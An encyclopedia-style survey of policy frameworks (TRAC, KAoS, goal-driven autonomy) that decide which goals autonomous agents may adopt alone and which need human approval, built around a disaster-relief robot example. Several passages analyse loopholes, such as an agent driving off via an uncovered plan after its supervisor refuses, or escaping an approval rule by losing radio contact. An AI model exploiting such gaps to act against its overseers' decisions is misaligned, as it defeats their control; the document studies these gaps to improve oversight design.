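# Policies that set which goals an agent may adopt alone and which need human approval

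## Goals, policies and human approval

An autonomous agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that chooses its own steps toward a goal. Some agents also choose among goals. A robot surveying roads after a hurricane may learn of injured people nearby and set the survey aside, and its operators may or may not want it to do that without asking. From about 2000, several research groups wrote explicit rules, which they called policies, for which goals an agent could adopt alone, which it had to adopt, and when it needed a person's approval first. The main systems are TRAC, from the research institute SRI International in California; KAoS, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC); and Electric Elves, from the University of Southern California. Later researchers expressed policies in a formal logic, AOPL, and wrote permission rules for agents built on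 language models.

A rule can govern an agent's actions, such as driving over a certain bridge, or the goals it commits to, such as carrying out a rescue. Software outside the agent can check its actions, but checking its commitments requires access to its decision process, and the systems differ considerably in how much of that access they had.

### How an agent takes on a goal

Much of this work assumed a BDI agent, which a programmer gives explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs describe the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. It also has a library of plans, each with a cue (the kind of goal or event that calls for it) and preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it.

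*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), the paper that introduced TRAC, describes the cycle that such an agent repeats. Suppose the survey robot is halfway through a task of priority 5 when it receives a radio report of twelve people hurt in a village, with severity 8. (Both scales run from 0 to 10 and come from Myers and Morley's test setting, a simulated relief operation in Central America.) At the start of the cycle, the agent collects all new goals and events. A goal can come from a person, from another agent or from the agent itself; the radio report is an event, a change in the robot's beliefs. Next, the agent finds the applicable plans, meaning those whose cue matches a new goal or event and whose preconditions hold. It chooses some of these plans and creates an intention for each. Then it executes a limited number of steps of every current intention.

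Goal adoption is the step by which an agent commits itself to a new goal or task, and it happens when the agent chooses that goal. If a robot is considering a rescue in a village, the rescue is only one of several possibilities until the robot chooses it. Once the robot intends to reach the village, it has adopted the rescue, even if it has not yet moved.

The same choice determines what happens to the survey. Myers and Morley's agents can respond to an event by ignoring it, registering it as a new task or adopting a new task to deal with it. They can also abandon their current task, postpone it or transfer it back to a coordinating agent. Each of these options is a plan in the library, and a response usually combines a few of them. Since an agent in the simulation could have only one active task, a robot that adopted the rescue also had to abandon, postpone or transfer the survey. Software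 that monitored only the motors would not detect any of this until the robot left its route.

An agent may also reconsider its goals after adopting them. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, point out that an agent in a changing environment, such as a rescue robot, has to deliberate as part of its execution cycle so that it can revisit and correct its decisions. It may therefore drop a goal soon after a person approves it, and a rule that covers only adoption would not prevent this.

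### Decide alone, ask first, never

A policy can leave the decision about the village to the robot. It might allow the robot to switch tasks whenever the severity of an emergency exceeds the priority of its current work. With a severity of 8 and a priority of 5, the robot goes, and its supervisor, who has the authority to approve or refuse its proposals, finds out afterwards.

A stricter policy makes the robot propose the step and wait for its supervisor's approval. One of Myers and Morley's examples requires an agent to get permission before abandoning any survey task with a priority above 3, which would cover this survey. If the supervisor refuses, the robot tries its next-best response, perhaps registering the emergency so that another vehicle can go.

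The policy can also forbid the step altogether. If the robot carries the only working radio relay in the valley, its operators may want it to stay put whatever happens. Approval would then not be enough to let it move, and someone with the authority would have to change the policy.

A rule about abandoning goals does not apply to a robot that postpones its survey, even if the survey then waits for days. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to consider each kind of goal change separately. Making the robot ask about every change could overload the supervisor, whose attention is limited. Myers and Morley chose disaster relief partly because the operation was too large and complicated for a human commander to manage agent by agent.

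### What "policy" means

In this literature, a policy is an explicit, enforceable rule about what an agent may or must do in a given situation. A positive authorization policy permits a class of actions, and a negative one forbids it. A positive obligation policy requires a class of actions, and a negative one waives the requirement. KAoS uses all four types. Usage varied before KAoS. Lupu and Sloman, for example, count "must not" as an obligation in *Conflict analysis for management policies*.

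"Decide alone" corresponds to a positive authorization and "never" to a negative one. "Ask first" fits less neatly because it amounts to a permission that takes effect only with approval. TRAC has a separate kind of rule for it, the permission requirement. None of these rules requires the robot to act. For that, its operators need an obligation, such as a duty to respond to every medical emergency involving more than ten people. Lupu and Sloman describe the general case of a conflict between duties and prohibitions, in which an obligation policy requires an activity that a negative authorization policy forbids. The robot would face this conflict if the only road to the village crossed a bridge that its operators had put off limits.

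No one can write a rule for every situation, so a system also needs a default modality, which determines whether an action is allowed when no policy applies. Either everything is allowed unless a rule forbids it, or everything is forbidden unless a rule allows it. Myers and Morley chose the permissive default because they had in mind settings where agents need a high degree of autonomy. If nobody wrote a rule about chemical spills, a robot with a permissive default may drive toward a spill without asking, while a robot with a prohibitive default will stay where it is even when it could have helped.

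The word "policy" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. There, a policy is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and it describes the agent's entire behaviour. A policy in the management sense covers only certain situations, and people can read and edit it. When it permits several actions, the agent still has to choose one. One machine can have both kinds of policy. For example, a robot could learn a mapping that sends it to the village, and its operators could add a rule that makes it wait for approval before it sets out.

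### From computer networks to agents

The management sense of "policy" comes from the administration of large computer systems. By the early 1990s, automated programs called "managers" monitored and adjusted many components of these systems. If programmers wrote the operating rules into the managers' code, they had to rewrite the managers whenever a rule changed. Sloman, in *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems*, proposed keeping the policy separate from the managers that interpret it, so that administrators could change a manager's behaviour by changing the policy and could reuse the same manager in a different environment. Moffett and Sloman had published a study of policy hierarchies in such systems in 1993. Marriott, Sloman and Yialelis (1995), in *Management Policy Service for Distributed Systems*, offered a notation for authorization policies, which define what a manager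 may do, and obligation policies, which define what it must do.

*Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management* (Lupu and Sloman, 1999) starts from the requirement that a large system must be able to evolve without a complete shutdown. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) presents a common language for security policies on firewalls, operating systems, databases and Java programs. Ponder's obligation policies are rules that specify what action to take when an event occurs, if a given condition holds. Bradshaw and Uszok, who worked on KAoS at IHMC, and Montanari trace the idea of machine-enforceable policies to the growing complexity of systems and networks.

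Agent researchers inherited the separation of rules from code, which lets them revise rules at run time. They also inherited a way of writing rules about actions rather than goals. Lupu and Sloman define authorization by what a manager may do to a set of target objects, regardless of the manager's goals. That is reasonable for a program that resets routers, but it does not address whether a program that can choose its own goals may stop surveying roads and start rescuing people.

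Myers and Morley observed that much policy-based management specified new behaviours for the managers, whereas their own guidance on strategy ranked alternatives already in an agent's plan library. They liked the idea of adding behaviours at run time but thought it needed careful control, since a user might create an incorrect or dangerous capability.

### From levels of autonomy to single goals

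The other motive was dissatisfaction with fixed levels of autonomy, which place an agent on a scale from close human control to independence. Myers and Morley objected that existing models of authority were generally static, and that designers often derived them from an organization's structure. They wanted requirements that a supervisor could change during a job. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy, the ability to change how much an agent decides without a person while the system is running.

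*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) still uses levels, defining five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Such levels are easy to understand and to compare across products. But the survey robot's operators may want to be observers when it picks a route and approvers when it abandons a survey, and a single level for the whole robot cannot express both.

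A group at the University of Texas at Austin had already divided autonomy up by goal in a design called *Sensible Agents*. *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems* describes an agent that assigns a distinct autonomy level to each goal for which it bears some responsibility. The level has four components: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin published on the specification and adjustment of agent autonomy in 1999, and their 2002 paper, *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, illustrates the goal-by-goal view with the old dispute over whether a thermostat is autonomous. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range without help, but it does not choose its own set point. If autonomy is judged separately for each goal, the remaining disagreement is mostly about which goal matters more.

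Other agents, including people, can intervene by changing an agent's environment, influencing its beliefs, or taking part in decisions about which goals and subgoals it pursues. Barber and Martin treat freedom from the last kind of intervention as the main dimension of autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which the process for deciding how to pursue that goal is free of intervention by any other agent. In their scheme, agents can also change, at run time, who makes the decisions for a goal and who must carry them out.

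The definition takes the goal as given and concerns who decides how to pursue it. It covers the rescue only if we treat the rescue as a subgoal of a larger goal, such as helping the relief effort. That works well enough as long as the agent's larger goal is clear and the new goal plainly serves it.

### Agents that formulate goals after a surprise

Myers and Morley assumed that an agent's plan library covers all the activities its tasks require. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, studied what an agent should do when events depart from its plan. They introduced goal-driven autonomy, a model in which an agent notices an unexpected event and may form a new goal in response. They tested ARTUE, an agent based on this model, in a Navy training simulation.

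In this model, the planner produces a sequence of actions and lists the states it expects after each one. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, define four tasks that the agent performs as it carries out the plan. Discrepancy detection compares the observed state with the expected one. If they differ, explanation generation produces a hypothesis about the cause. Goal generation then proposes a goal in response, if the situation warrants one. Finally, goal management updates the pending goals, sometimes deleting or modifying old ones, and selects the next goal for the planner.

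Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, reports a trial on a small unmanned underwater vehicle ordered to survey a region and return. During the mission, the experimenters simulated the approach of an unexpected surface vessel. The agent treated engine noise alone as a discrepancy but formulated no new goal. If there were also active sonar pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was in range, adopted the goal of reaching a safe point, and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and in six runs in Chesapeake Bay. The researchers had specified retreat as the proper response to pings, so in effect they had approved that one change of goal in advance.

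None of the four tasks includes human approval. It fits most naturally between goal generation and goal management, when the new goal has been proposed but has not yet replaced another. The supervisor could then review the surprise, the agent's explanation and the proposed goal together. Goal management would need its own check, since the agent can drop or alter a pending goal there. Waiting until the planner has produced actions would be too late for many purposes. The underwater vehicle travelled to waypoints both during its survey and when it retreated, so a rule about permitted movements could have allowed both without flagging the change of goal.

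Some agents of this type ask people about goals because they lack knowledge, rather than to get permission. Powell and colleagues built a version of ARTUE that queries an expert when the current situation does not closely resemble its stored cases. With automated stand-ins for the expert, it averaged 11.2 queries over a 30-trial training run in one scenario and 26.9 in another. The agent asks less as it learns, and in the first scenario 90 percent of the queries came in the first ten trials. A permission requirement has to keep working when the agent is confident, even if it is wrong.

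Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", but he considers agents that use it most useful when the operator is not always available, and such agents can be hard to constrain. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks. If it has to ask before changing its goal, its operators need to decide before launch what it should do when nobody can answer, and whether it must carry on with the old goal or may act on the new one.

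## TRAC: rules for when an agent must ask before changing tasks

In TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), the human check comes when an agent is choosing among its plans, before it commits to one. Myers and Morley designed the framework for a person who supervises a group of agents through a long operation, assigning tasks and limiting how the agents carry them out. The agents' plans already cover the work, so the supervisor contributes experience and preferences, and an agent asks a question only when someone has written a rule requiring it.

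Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make three kinds of decision on its own initiative: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which plan to use when several apply, and which values to fill in for the plan's variables. For the robot that hears of twelve injured people while surveying roads, these come down to whether it reacts to the report at all, whether it sets off at once or leaves the job to another vehicle, and which route or staging base it uses. A supervisor can reserve some of these decisions and leave the rest to the agent. Besides the permission requirement, which makes the agent get sign-off before a described class of actions, TRAC has the consultation requirement, which passes a described class of choices to the supervisor. (TRAC also has strategy preference rules, which recommend one response over another without making the agent ask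 anything.)

### TIGER, the disaster-relief testbed

TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response) is a prototype that runs in a simulation of a major hurricane. Each simulated truck and helicopter has its own controlling agent, which runs on an older BDI system called PRS. A separate agent communicates with simulated local officials and relief organizations. A coordinator agent sits between all of these agents and the human supervisor. Other parts of the relief operation send it requests, for example to find out which bridges are still standing in a region or how much food and water a town needs. The coordinator pools the requests and matches them with free vehicles based on each vehicle's type and location, the properties of the task and road conditions.

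In an emergency, the coordinator bypasses the pool, picks a suitable vehicle and gives the event directly to its agent, which may be busy with another task. An agent has one active task and can also have tasks waiting and tasks it has set aside. The programmers tagged each emergency response plan with one or more of six features.

| Feature | What a plan with this tag does | In the village example |
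|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Ignores the event | The robot carries on surveying |
| Register | Creates a new task for responding to the event | The rescue goes on record as a task, but the robot does not take it on |
| Adopt | Takes on a new task to respond to the event | The robot commits itself to the rescue |
| Abandon | Gives up the active task completely | The survey ends unfinished |
| Postpone | Puts the active task aside while another runs | The survey waits |
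| Transfer | Returns the active task to the coordinator | Another vehicle may finish the survey |

A plan for driving to the village now and finishing the survey afterwards would carry both the Adopt and Postpone tags. TRAC's rules refer to these tags instead of to particular plans, so the supervisor doesn't need to know the plan library, and a rule also covers plans that someone adds and tags later. But the rules depend on correct tagging. If a programmer writes a plan that drops the current task and forgets the Abandon tag, a rule about abandoning won't apply to it.

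Ignoring an event has its own tag, so a supervisor can require an agent to ask before ignoring a medical emergency, even though a truck that ignores one keeps driving as before.

### The parts of a permission requirement

A permission requirement has two parts. The agent context describes the agent states in which the rule applies, and the activity specification describes the actions that the agent needs its supervisor's approval to take in those states.

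The context can set conditions on a BDI agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief condition concerns the state of the world, such as whether the vehicle is in radio contact. A desire condition names the goal or event that motivates the action. An intention condition describes something the agent is already doing. Any condition the rule's author leaves blank places no limit on the rule.

Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, write an activity specification as ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩. F⁺ is the set of features that a plan must have, and F⁻ is the set that it must not have. R is a list of roles, which are named slots corresponding to variables in the plan, such as Start and Destination in a plan for finding a route. The formula φ places conditions on whatever fills those slots. Their example picks out plans that have the feature Survey, lack the feature Heuristic,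 and have a start and destination in the same sector. In general, a plan p with its variables filled in fits the specification when

F⁺ ⊆ features(p), F⁻ ∩ features(p) = ∅, and φ is true of the values that p gives to the roles in R.

The two most important roles for task changes are Current-Task, the task the agent would abandon or transfer, and New-Task, the task it would adopt, register or ignore.

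### Surveys for the Ops Manager

Myers and Morley use this notation to formalize the instruction "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager". The required feature is Abandon, the role is Current-Task, and the constraint is that Current-Task must be a survey. The Ops Manager appears in the context, as part of a desire. This desire is the agent's goal of fulfilling a survey request from the Ops Manager, at any location and with any priority. The requester is probably specified there because a TIGER task has fields for location, priority, type, deadline and status, but none for who requested it.

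Under this rule, an agent must ask before dropping the Ops Manager's survey, but not before postponing the survey, transferring it to the coordinator, or dropping an evacuation.

Whether the rule applies can depend on how the desire condition is interpreted. In 2001, Myers and Morley described it as the high-level motivation for the action under consideration. If a truck abandons a survey because the survey is going badly, the survey request is plausibly that motivation. But if it leaves to help injured people, the motivation is the emergency, and on a strict reading the rule would not apply in the case where the Ops Manager has most reason to want it. By 2002, they had refined the condition so that it could refer to the goal for which the agent is now choosing a plan, to that goal and its ancestors, or to any goal the agent has. Under the last option, the survey request counts even while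 the agent is responding to the emergency.

That wider reading can make the agent ask too often. Suppose a truck is surveying roads for the medical team and has a survey for the Ops Manager waiting. Because it has a goal from the Ops Manager and its current task is a survey, it would have to ask before abandoning the medical team's survey. The rule doesn't tie the Ops Manager's request to the task that the truck would abandon. An extra constraint could do this, for instance by requiring the request's location to match that of Current-Task.

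### A rule for adopting a rescue

The same notation can express rules about adopting goals. An example, not taken from Myers and Morley, is "While in radio contact and carrying out a survey, get permission before adopting a rescue task." The table shows it next to their rule about surveys.

| Part of the rule | Survey rule (Myers and Morley) | Rescue rule (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | None | The vehicle is in radio contact |
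| Desire | Fulfil a survey request from the Ops Manager | None |
| Intention | None | An activity with the feature Survey |
| Required feature | Abandon | Adopt |
| Prohibited features | None | None |
| Role | Current-Task | New-Task |
| Constraint on the role | The task is a survey | The task is a rescue |

If the survey robot prefers to adopt the village rescue as a goal, it now has to ask before it forms the intention to go. An idle truck would go without asking because it isn't surveying. A surveying truck that had lost its radio signal would also go without asking.

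The rule applies to the plan an agent uses to take on a task, not to the goal. This works in TIGER because the programmers wrote task adoption as a separate step with its own tag. If an agent picked up a new goal halfway through another plan, the rule would not apply unless the plan for that goal also had the Adopt tag.

Tags can also be broader than a supervisor expects. In the plan library that Myers and Morley published in 2002, a busy agent can queue a new task, and the plan for doing so is tagged both Adopt and Delay because the agent has decided to do the task later. The rescue rule would therefore make the agent ask before even queueing a rescue. A supervisor who found this excessive could list Delay as a prohibited feature. The agent could then queue the rescue without asking and set off after finishing the survey. The rule would no longer apply because the agent would not be surveying,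 so the agent would carry out a rescue that nobody had approved.

### Consultation instead of permission

Myers and Morley give "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases" as an example of a consultation requirement. The rule has the usual agent context, here the belief that the vehicle is in radio contact, but it has a decision specification instead of an activity specification. The decision specification names a role, here Staging-Base. Whenever the agent has to choose a value for that role, it passes the choice to the supervisor.

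With a permission requirement, the agent makes a proposal and the supervisor can only accept or reject it. A supervisor who would prefer a different staging base might have to keep rejecting proposals until the agent proposed the right one. Consultation lets the supervisor name the base directly, but the supervisor then has to know the alternatives well enough to pick one. It also gives the supervisor no chance to say that the agent should not set up a base at all.

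Consultation in TRAC was also meant to cover the choice of actions, as in "Consult when determining a response to survey task failure". The formal definition handles only values for variables, so it doesn't obviously cover this example. The implementation described for TIGER covers permission requirements, and only for the agents that control vehicles and communications. The coordinator, which assigns emergencies to trucks, is not subject to them.

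Under the radio condition in the staging-base rule, the rule stops applying when the vehicle loses contact with its supervisor, and the agent chooses for itself. That seems reasonable for the location of a base. It is more questionable for the rescue rule, because a truck would become free to change tasks by driving into a valley with no signal. Without the radio condition, however, the agent would have to ask someone it could not reach. Myers and Morley specify what the agent does after approval or denial, but give no time limit or fallback for a request that gets no answer.

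### What a refusal achieves

Myers and Morley implemented enforcement through metalevel plans, which control how an agent selects and executes its other plans. The interpreter finds the applicable plans as usual and ranks them by the preferences in force. The metalevel plans then check the top-ranked plan against the permission requirements. The agent asks the supervisor if a requirement matches and otherwise goes ahead. If the supervisor refuses, the interpreter repeats the check on the next plan in the ranking, until it finds a permissible plan or has none left. The whole procedure runs inside the agent, so it depends on the agent carrying out the check as written.

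The plans that Myers and Morley gave TIGER in 2002 are a good test of what a refusal accomplishes. A truck that is busy with a survey when a rescue comes in might have four to choose from:

1. Pause the survey and go to the village now (Adopt, DelayCurrent).
2. End the survey and go now (Adopt, DropCurrent).
3. Finish the survey and then go (Adopt, Delay).
4. Leave the rescue to other vehicles (Ignore).

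DelayCurrent and DropCurrent correspond to the earlier tags Postpone and Abandon. TIGER offers the plans for going immediately only under certain conditions, including a strategy preference rule that favours them.

Suppose the agent ranks ending the survey first, and the Ops Manager's rule is in force. The agent asks, and the supervisor says no. The agent then considers pausing the survey, finds that no rule covers it, and drives to the village despite the supervisor's refusal.

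Whether the refusal helped depends on the reason for it. An agent that pauses a survey records it as pending and can come back to it, while one that ends a survey records it as ignored. The refusal was therefore useful if the Ops Manager only needed the survey done eventually, but useless if the Ops Manager wanted the truck to keep surveying that afternoon. The agent cannot tell which was the case, because it receives only a yes or no about one plan.

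It would help if the request also told the supervisor what the agent would do if refused. Refusing to let a truck end its survey is easy if the truck will pause the survey instead, but much harder if it will leave twelve injured people to whichever vehicle turns up.

Under the rescue rule, a supervisor who does not want the truck to take on the rescue may have to refuse three times before the agent reaches the plan for leaving it to others, because three of the four plans carry the Adopt tag. If the other vehicles are also surveying, their agents may then ask the same supervisor the same question. Myers and Morley do not describe a way for one refusal to cover a group of similar plans.

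A supervisor who wants the truck to stay on its survey can write rules about postponing and transferring as well as abandoning. Each needs its own rule, because a plan matches a rule only if it has all the rule's required features. A single rule listing Abandon, Postpone and Transfer would catch only a plan that did all three. Alternatively, the supervisor can write one rule about what the unwanted plans have in common. Plans that take the truck to the village immediately all adopt the rescue and lack the Delay tag, but a rule based on those two features brings back the loophole about queued tasks.

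With this plan library, the interpreter will rarely run out of options, because the plan for ignoring a task is always applicable. It could run out only if the supervisor also required permission to ignore a task and then refused it. If the agent had ranked ignoring first, that refusal could lead it to choose the rescue, the next plan on its list. If no other plan applied, the interpreter would choose nothing, and the truck would presumably continue its survey as if it had ignored the emergency. A veto can therefore steer an agent toward a response only if that response is already among its applicable plans.

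### Whether permission requirements can conflict

In 2002 Myers and Morley wrote that conflicts "cannot arise with adjustable autonomy guidance", the category that includes permission and consultation requirements. They gave no argument for this, as their paper dealt with conflicts among strategy preferences, but one is easy to supply for permission requirements. A requirement applies to a plan when its context matches the agent's current state and its activity specification matches the plan. The agent needs approval for the plan if and only if at least one requirement applies, so several requirements can apply without conflicting.

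No set of permission requirements can require an agent both to ask and not to ask about the same plan, because a new requirement can add to the plans that need sign-off but can never remove any. If two requirements apply to the same plan, one question to the supervisor satisfies both.

The argument works only because TRAC has no rules that exempt an agent from asking. Suppose the supervisor requires agents to get permission before abandoning any survey, and later decides that agents responding to medical emergencies should be exempt. If the exemption were a separate rule, it would conflict with the original whenever a truck abandoned a survey to help injured people. In TRAC, the supervisor must narrow the original rule instead. This is manageable with five rules but could become tedious with fifty, since every rule that covers the case would need the same exception.

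Consistent rules can still produce awkward results. If an agent needs permission both to adopt a rescue and to ignore one, it must consult the supervisor either way, and a slow answer delays both choices. A supervisor may also choose a staging base under a consultation requirement and then refuse the plan that needed it. The consistency claim also assumes that only one person answers the agent. If two people have authority, one could approve a rescue that the other refuses, and TRAC has no rule for deciding between them.

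Permission requirements can also stop an agent from following a strategy preference, such as one that recommends taking on medical emergencies. The preference affects how the agent ranks its plans, but the permission check comes afterwards, so the supervisor's refusal overrides the preference.

### Changing the rules during an operation

The supervisor can write policies while the agents are running, as Myers and Morley (2001) also emphasize in *Human Directability of Agents*, so an operation might start with only a few permission requirements. The supervisor could add one for all new tasks in a certain valley after a bridge there collapses, and remove it once engineers repair the bridge.

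The check takes place when an agent selects a plan, so a new rule affects only choices the agent has yet to make. A new requirement to ask before adopting rescues would not stop a truck already on its way to one. Other rules may apply to the choices the truck makes as it goes, but the supervisor would need some other way to call it back. Similarly, a new rule about adoption may not apply when the agent starts a queued task, because it adopted that task under the old rules.

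Under TRAC's permissive default, the supervisor has to foresee which actions will need approval and describe them using the features and roles the programmers provided. TIGER has tags for abandoning and adopting tasks but none for, say, putting bystanders at risk. A supervisor worried about bystanders could approximate such a tag by listing locations or types of task, or ask the programmers to add one.

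### How far the prototype went

Myers and Morley described TIGER as being in its early stages, though they thought it already demonstrated the value of the approach. Neither their 2001 account nor *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* reports a controlled evaluation. The papers give no figures for how many questions a supervisor would face in a simulated day or how long injured people would wait for an answer, and they don't compare operations with and without permission requirements. Myers and Morley also left the design of the user interface out of scope, although how well a supervisor can judge a request must depend a good deal on how the system presents it. The prototype is evidence that programmers can build such a check into a BDI agent, but not that people can supervise a fleet this way.

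TIGER's tasks were also easier to govern than many real ones because each went to a single agent, which could complete it without coordinating with others. If two trucks had to carry a generator together, refusing to let one join could leave the other unable to move it. A rule applied to one agent at a time would not account for this. Myers and Morley listed guidance for groups of agents as future work.

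They also recognized that only the supervisor had control in TRAC. They suggested that, in some situations, an agent might instead open a discussion when following its guidance would interfere with its current goals. An agent that had to leave an emergency unanswered because of a badly written rule could then point out the problem.

SRI applied the same general approach to office software. *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) presents a new BDI system that supports reasoning about the agent's own operation and techniques for taking a user's advice. The system served as the basis for a manager's personal assistant. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) deals with a user who may delegate tasks that are infeasible or inconsistent with one another. It proposes a single mechanism for deciding which goals the agent should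 adopt and which existing commitments it should revise. TRAC had treated these as separate features of a plan, so a supervisor could require approval for adopting a rescue but have no say over what happened to the survey.

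## TRAC: standing instructions to take on tasks, and how conflicts are settled

Permission requirements can only restrict an agent, so a TRAC supervisor who wants the trucks to respond to serious medical emergencies needs a strategy preference rule. This is a standing instruction that the supervisor writes once and that applies whenever a situation fits. Some of these rules concern methods, such as asking aid organizations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast. Others specify which goals an agent should adopt.

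Standing instructions can contradict each other, and an agent may be too busy to follow one when it applies. Myers and Morley dealt with both problems in 2002, partly by letting agents interrupt their current work. As a result, an agent that follows an instruction to adopt one goal may have to give up another.

### An instruction to adopt emergencies

A strategy preference rule is a pair ⟨κ, α⟩, where κ is an agent context like the one in a permission requirement and α is an activity specification. The activity specification describes the plans that the agent should choose from when the context matches.

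Myers and Morley's main example is "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people". Its context matches when the agent is deciding how to respond to a new task that is a medical emergency affecting more than five people. Its activity specification contains only the required feature Adopt. When the survey robot hears about the twelve injured people, the rule therefore recommends any plan with the Adopt tag, including one that queues the rescue until the survey is finished. A supervisor who wants the robot to leave immediately has to list Delay as a prohibited feature.

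Myers and Morley's earlier version of the rule, from 2001, was more cautious. It covered medical emergencies involving more than ten people, and applied only if the emergency's severity exceeded the priority of the agent's current task. The village meets this test. The rule also gave the new task a priority equal to the emergency's severity. The 2002 rule doesn't compare severity with priority, so it covers minor emergencies, such as six people with sprained ankles, as well as severe ones, such as a collapsed hospital.

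This rule is the closest TRAC comes to a positive obligation, since it prescribes an action. It is weaker than an obligation because the agent may break it when other rules outweigh it.

### Why filtering failed

Under the semantics that Myers and Morley started from, strategy preference rules filtered the agent's plans. The agent found the plans applicable to a goal and the rules whose context matched its situation. It then discarded every plan that did not match those rules' recommendations and chose from the rest. A rule whose context did not match counted as satisfied, whatever the agent did.

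Together, the rules may eliminate every plan. Suppose the supervisor has written the emergency rule and also "Do not take on new tasks while surveying" (an illustration, not one of TIGER's rules). The first rule eliminates the plan for ignoring the village, and the second eliminates every plan for adopting the rescue, so the robot has no response to choose and presumably carries on surveying. The result is the same as if the second rule took precedence, though the supervisor never decided that it should.

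Myers and Morley call this a plan-selection conflict. It can also arise between rules that look compatible. Two rules might recommend different plans when the agent is allowed only one response per goal, or they might name different places for the same staging base. Two plans can also interfere with each other later on, for example if each is waiting for a resource that the other holds. Myers and Morley's method does not cover these indirect conflicts, because predicting them was still an open research problem.

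The second failure can occur with only one rule. Myers and Morley describe an emergency that arises when every vehicle is busy. All the plans for taking on the emergency require a free vehicle, so the only applicable plan is to ignore it. But ignoring it breaks the emergency rule, so the filter removes that plan too. They call this a situated conflict because the rule clashes with the agent's current state.

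The plans Myers and Morley list don't quite support this account. One of them, Delay-Response, applies when the vehicle is busy and has the Adopt tag, so the filter would keep it. The robot would then add the village to its queue and finish the survey first, which complies with the wording of the rule but may be of little use to the people in the village. If the supervisor prohibits Delay to close this gap, the conflict appears just as they describe it, because ignoring and queueing both break the rule, and leaving immediately requires a free vehicle.

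### Scoring plans instead of discarding them

The 2002 repair has two parts. The first replaces the filter with a score. Each strategy preference rule gets a priority, which is separate from the priority of any task, and Myers and Morley define the ranking of a plan p as

ranking(p) = (sum of the priorities of the rules that p satisfies) − (sum of the priorities of the rules that p violates).

The agent prefers the plan with the highest ranking. Breaking a rule now lowers a plan's ranking without eliminating the plan, so the agent can still choose a plan when rules contradict each other. If the emergency rule has priority 5 and the rule against new tasks has priority 3, adopting the rescue scores 5 − 3 = 2 and ignoring it scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot adopts the rescue.

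Every plan either satisfies or violates each rule, so its ranking under the formula equals the total priority of all the rules minus twice the total priority of those it violates. The first total is the same for every plan, so the agent chooses the plan whose violated rules have the lowest total priority. A rule whose context does not match adds the same amount to every plan's ranking and doesn't affect the choice.

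Several weak rules can also outweigh a strong one. If the supervisor adds another priority 3 rule that counts against adopting the rescue, adopting it would violate rules worth 6 in total, while ignoring it would violate only the emergency rule, worth 5, so the robot would stay on its survey. A supervisor who chose 5 just to mean "more important than 3" might not expect this. In 2001 Myers and Morley had settled direct contradictions by ranking the rules. Under a simple ranking, the emergency rule would override any number of lower rules, which is easier to predict but ignores how many of them the agent breaks.

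If two contradictory rules have the same priority, the plans they recommend may get the same score. Neither the formula nor the definition around it settles ties, so the agent needs some other way to pick a plan.

### Plans that free a busy vehicle

Scoring alone doesn't help a busy robot, because the plan for leaving immediately is still inapplicable. The second part of the repair gives the agent more plans to score.

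Myers and Morley start from plans that fit the goal but have an unmet precondition, in this case that the vehicle is available. They add resolution plans, which make such a precondition true. TIGER has two, one for pausing the current task and one for killing it. When a new task reaches a busy vehicle, the agent can combine either one with the blocked plan to form a proactive plan, which frees the vehicle and then starts the new task.

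A proactive plan has the features of both its components, so each of the two plans for an immediate trip to the village has either DropCurrent or DelayCurrent as well as Adopt. The supervisor's rules can use these features to distinguish between the two plans. Myers and Morley considered a simpler design, in which the ordinary rescue plan would include a step for making the vehicle available. But the agent would then choose between pausing and dropping the survey only after it had chosen the rescue plan, so the rules could not influence which combination it picked.

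Interrupting a physical task can be messy because restoring a saved state, as some software does after a failure, doesn't undo the task's effects in the world. Myers and Morley give the example of a truck that has loaded supplies for one town when it has to leave for another job. At the least, it might have to drop the supplies at a local depot so that another agent can deliver them. In the worst case, each combination of circumstances would need its own recovery procedure. Myers and Morley could write TIGER's resolution plans by hand because its tasks had fewer than five subtasks each and did not interact.

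### A worked example

Suppose the survey robot has two rules, with priorities invented for illustration. "Adopt the emergency" has priority 5. "Do not drop surveys" has priority 3 and lists DropCurrent as a prohibited feature. The robot has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Adopt the emergency (5) | Do not drop surveys (3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the emergency | Violates | Satisfies | −5 + 3 = −2 |
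| Kill the survey and go now | Satisfies | Violates | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Pause the survey and go now | Satisfies | Satisfies | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Finish the survey, then go | Satisfies | Satisfies | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Pausing the survey ranks above dropping it, which ranks above ignoring the emergency. But pausing ties with finishing the survey before starting the rescue, because both plans adopt the rescue and keep the survey. If the supervisor adds Delay to the emergency rule's prohibited features, finishing the survey first falls to −2 and pausing alone ranks highest.

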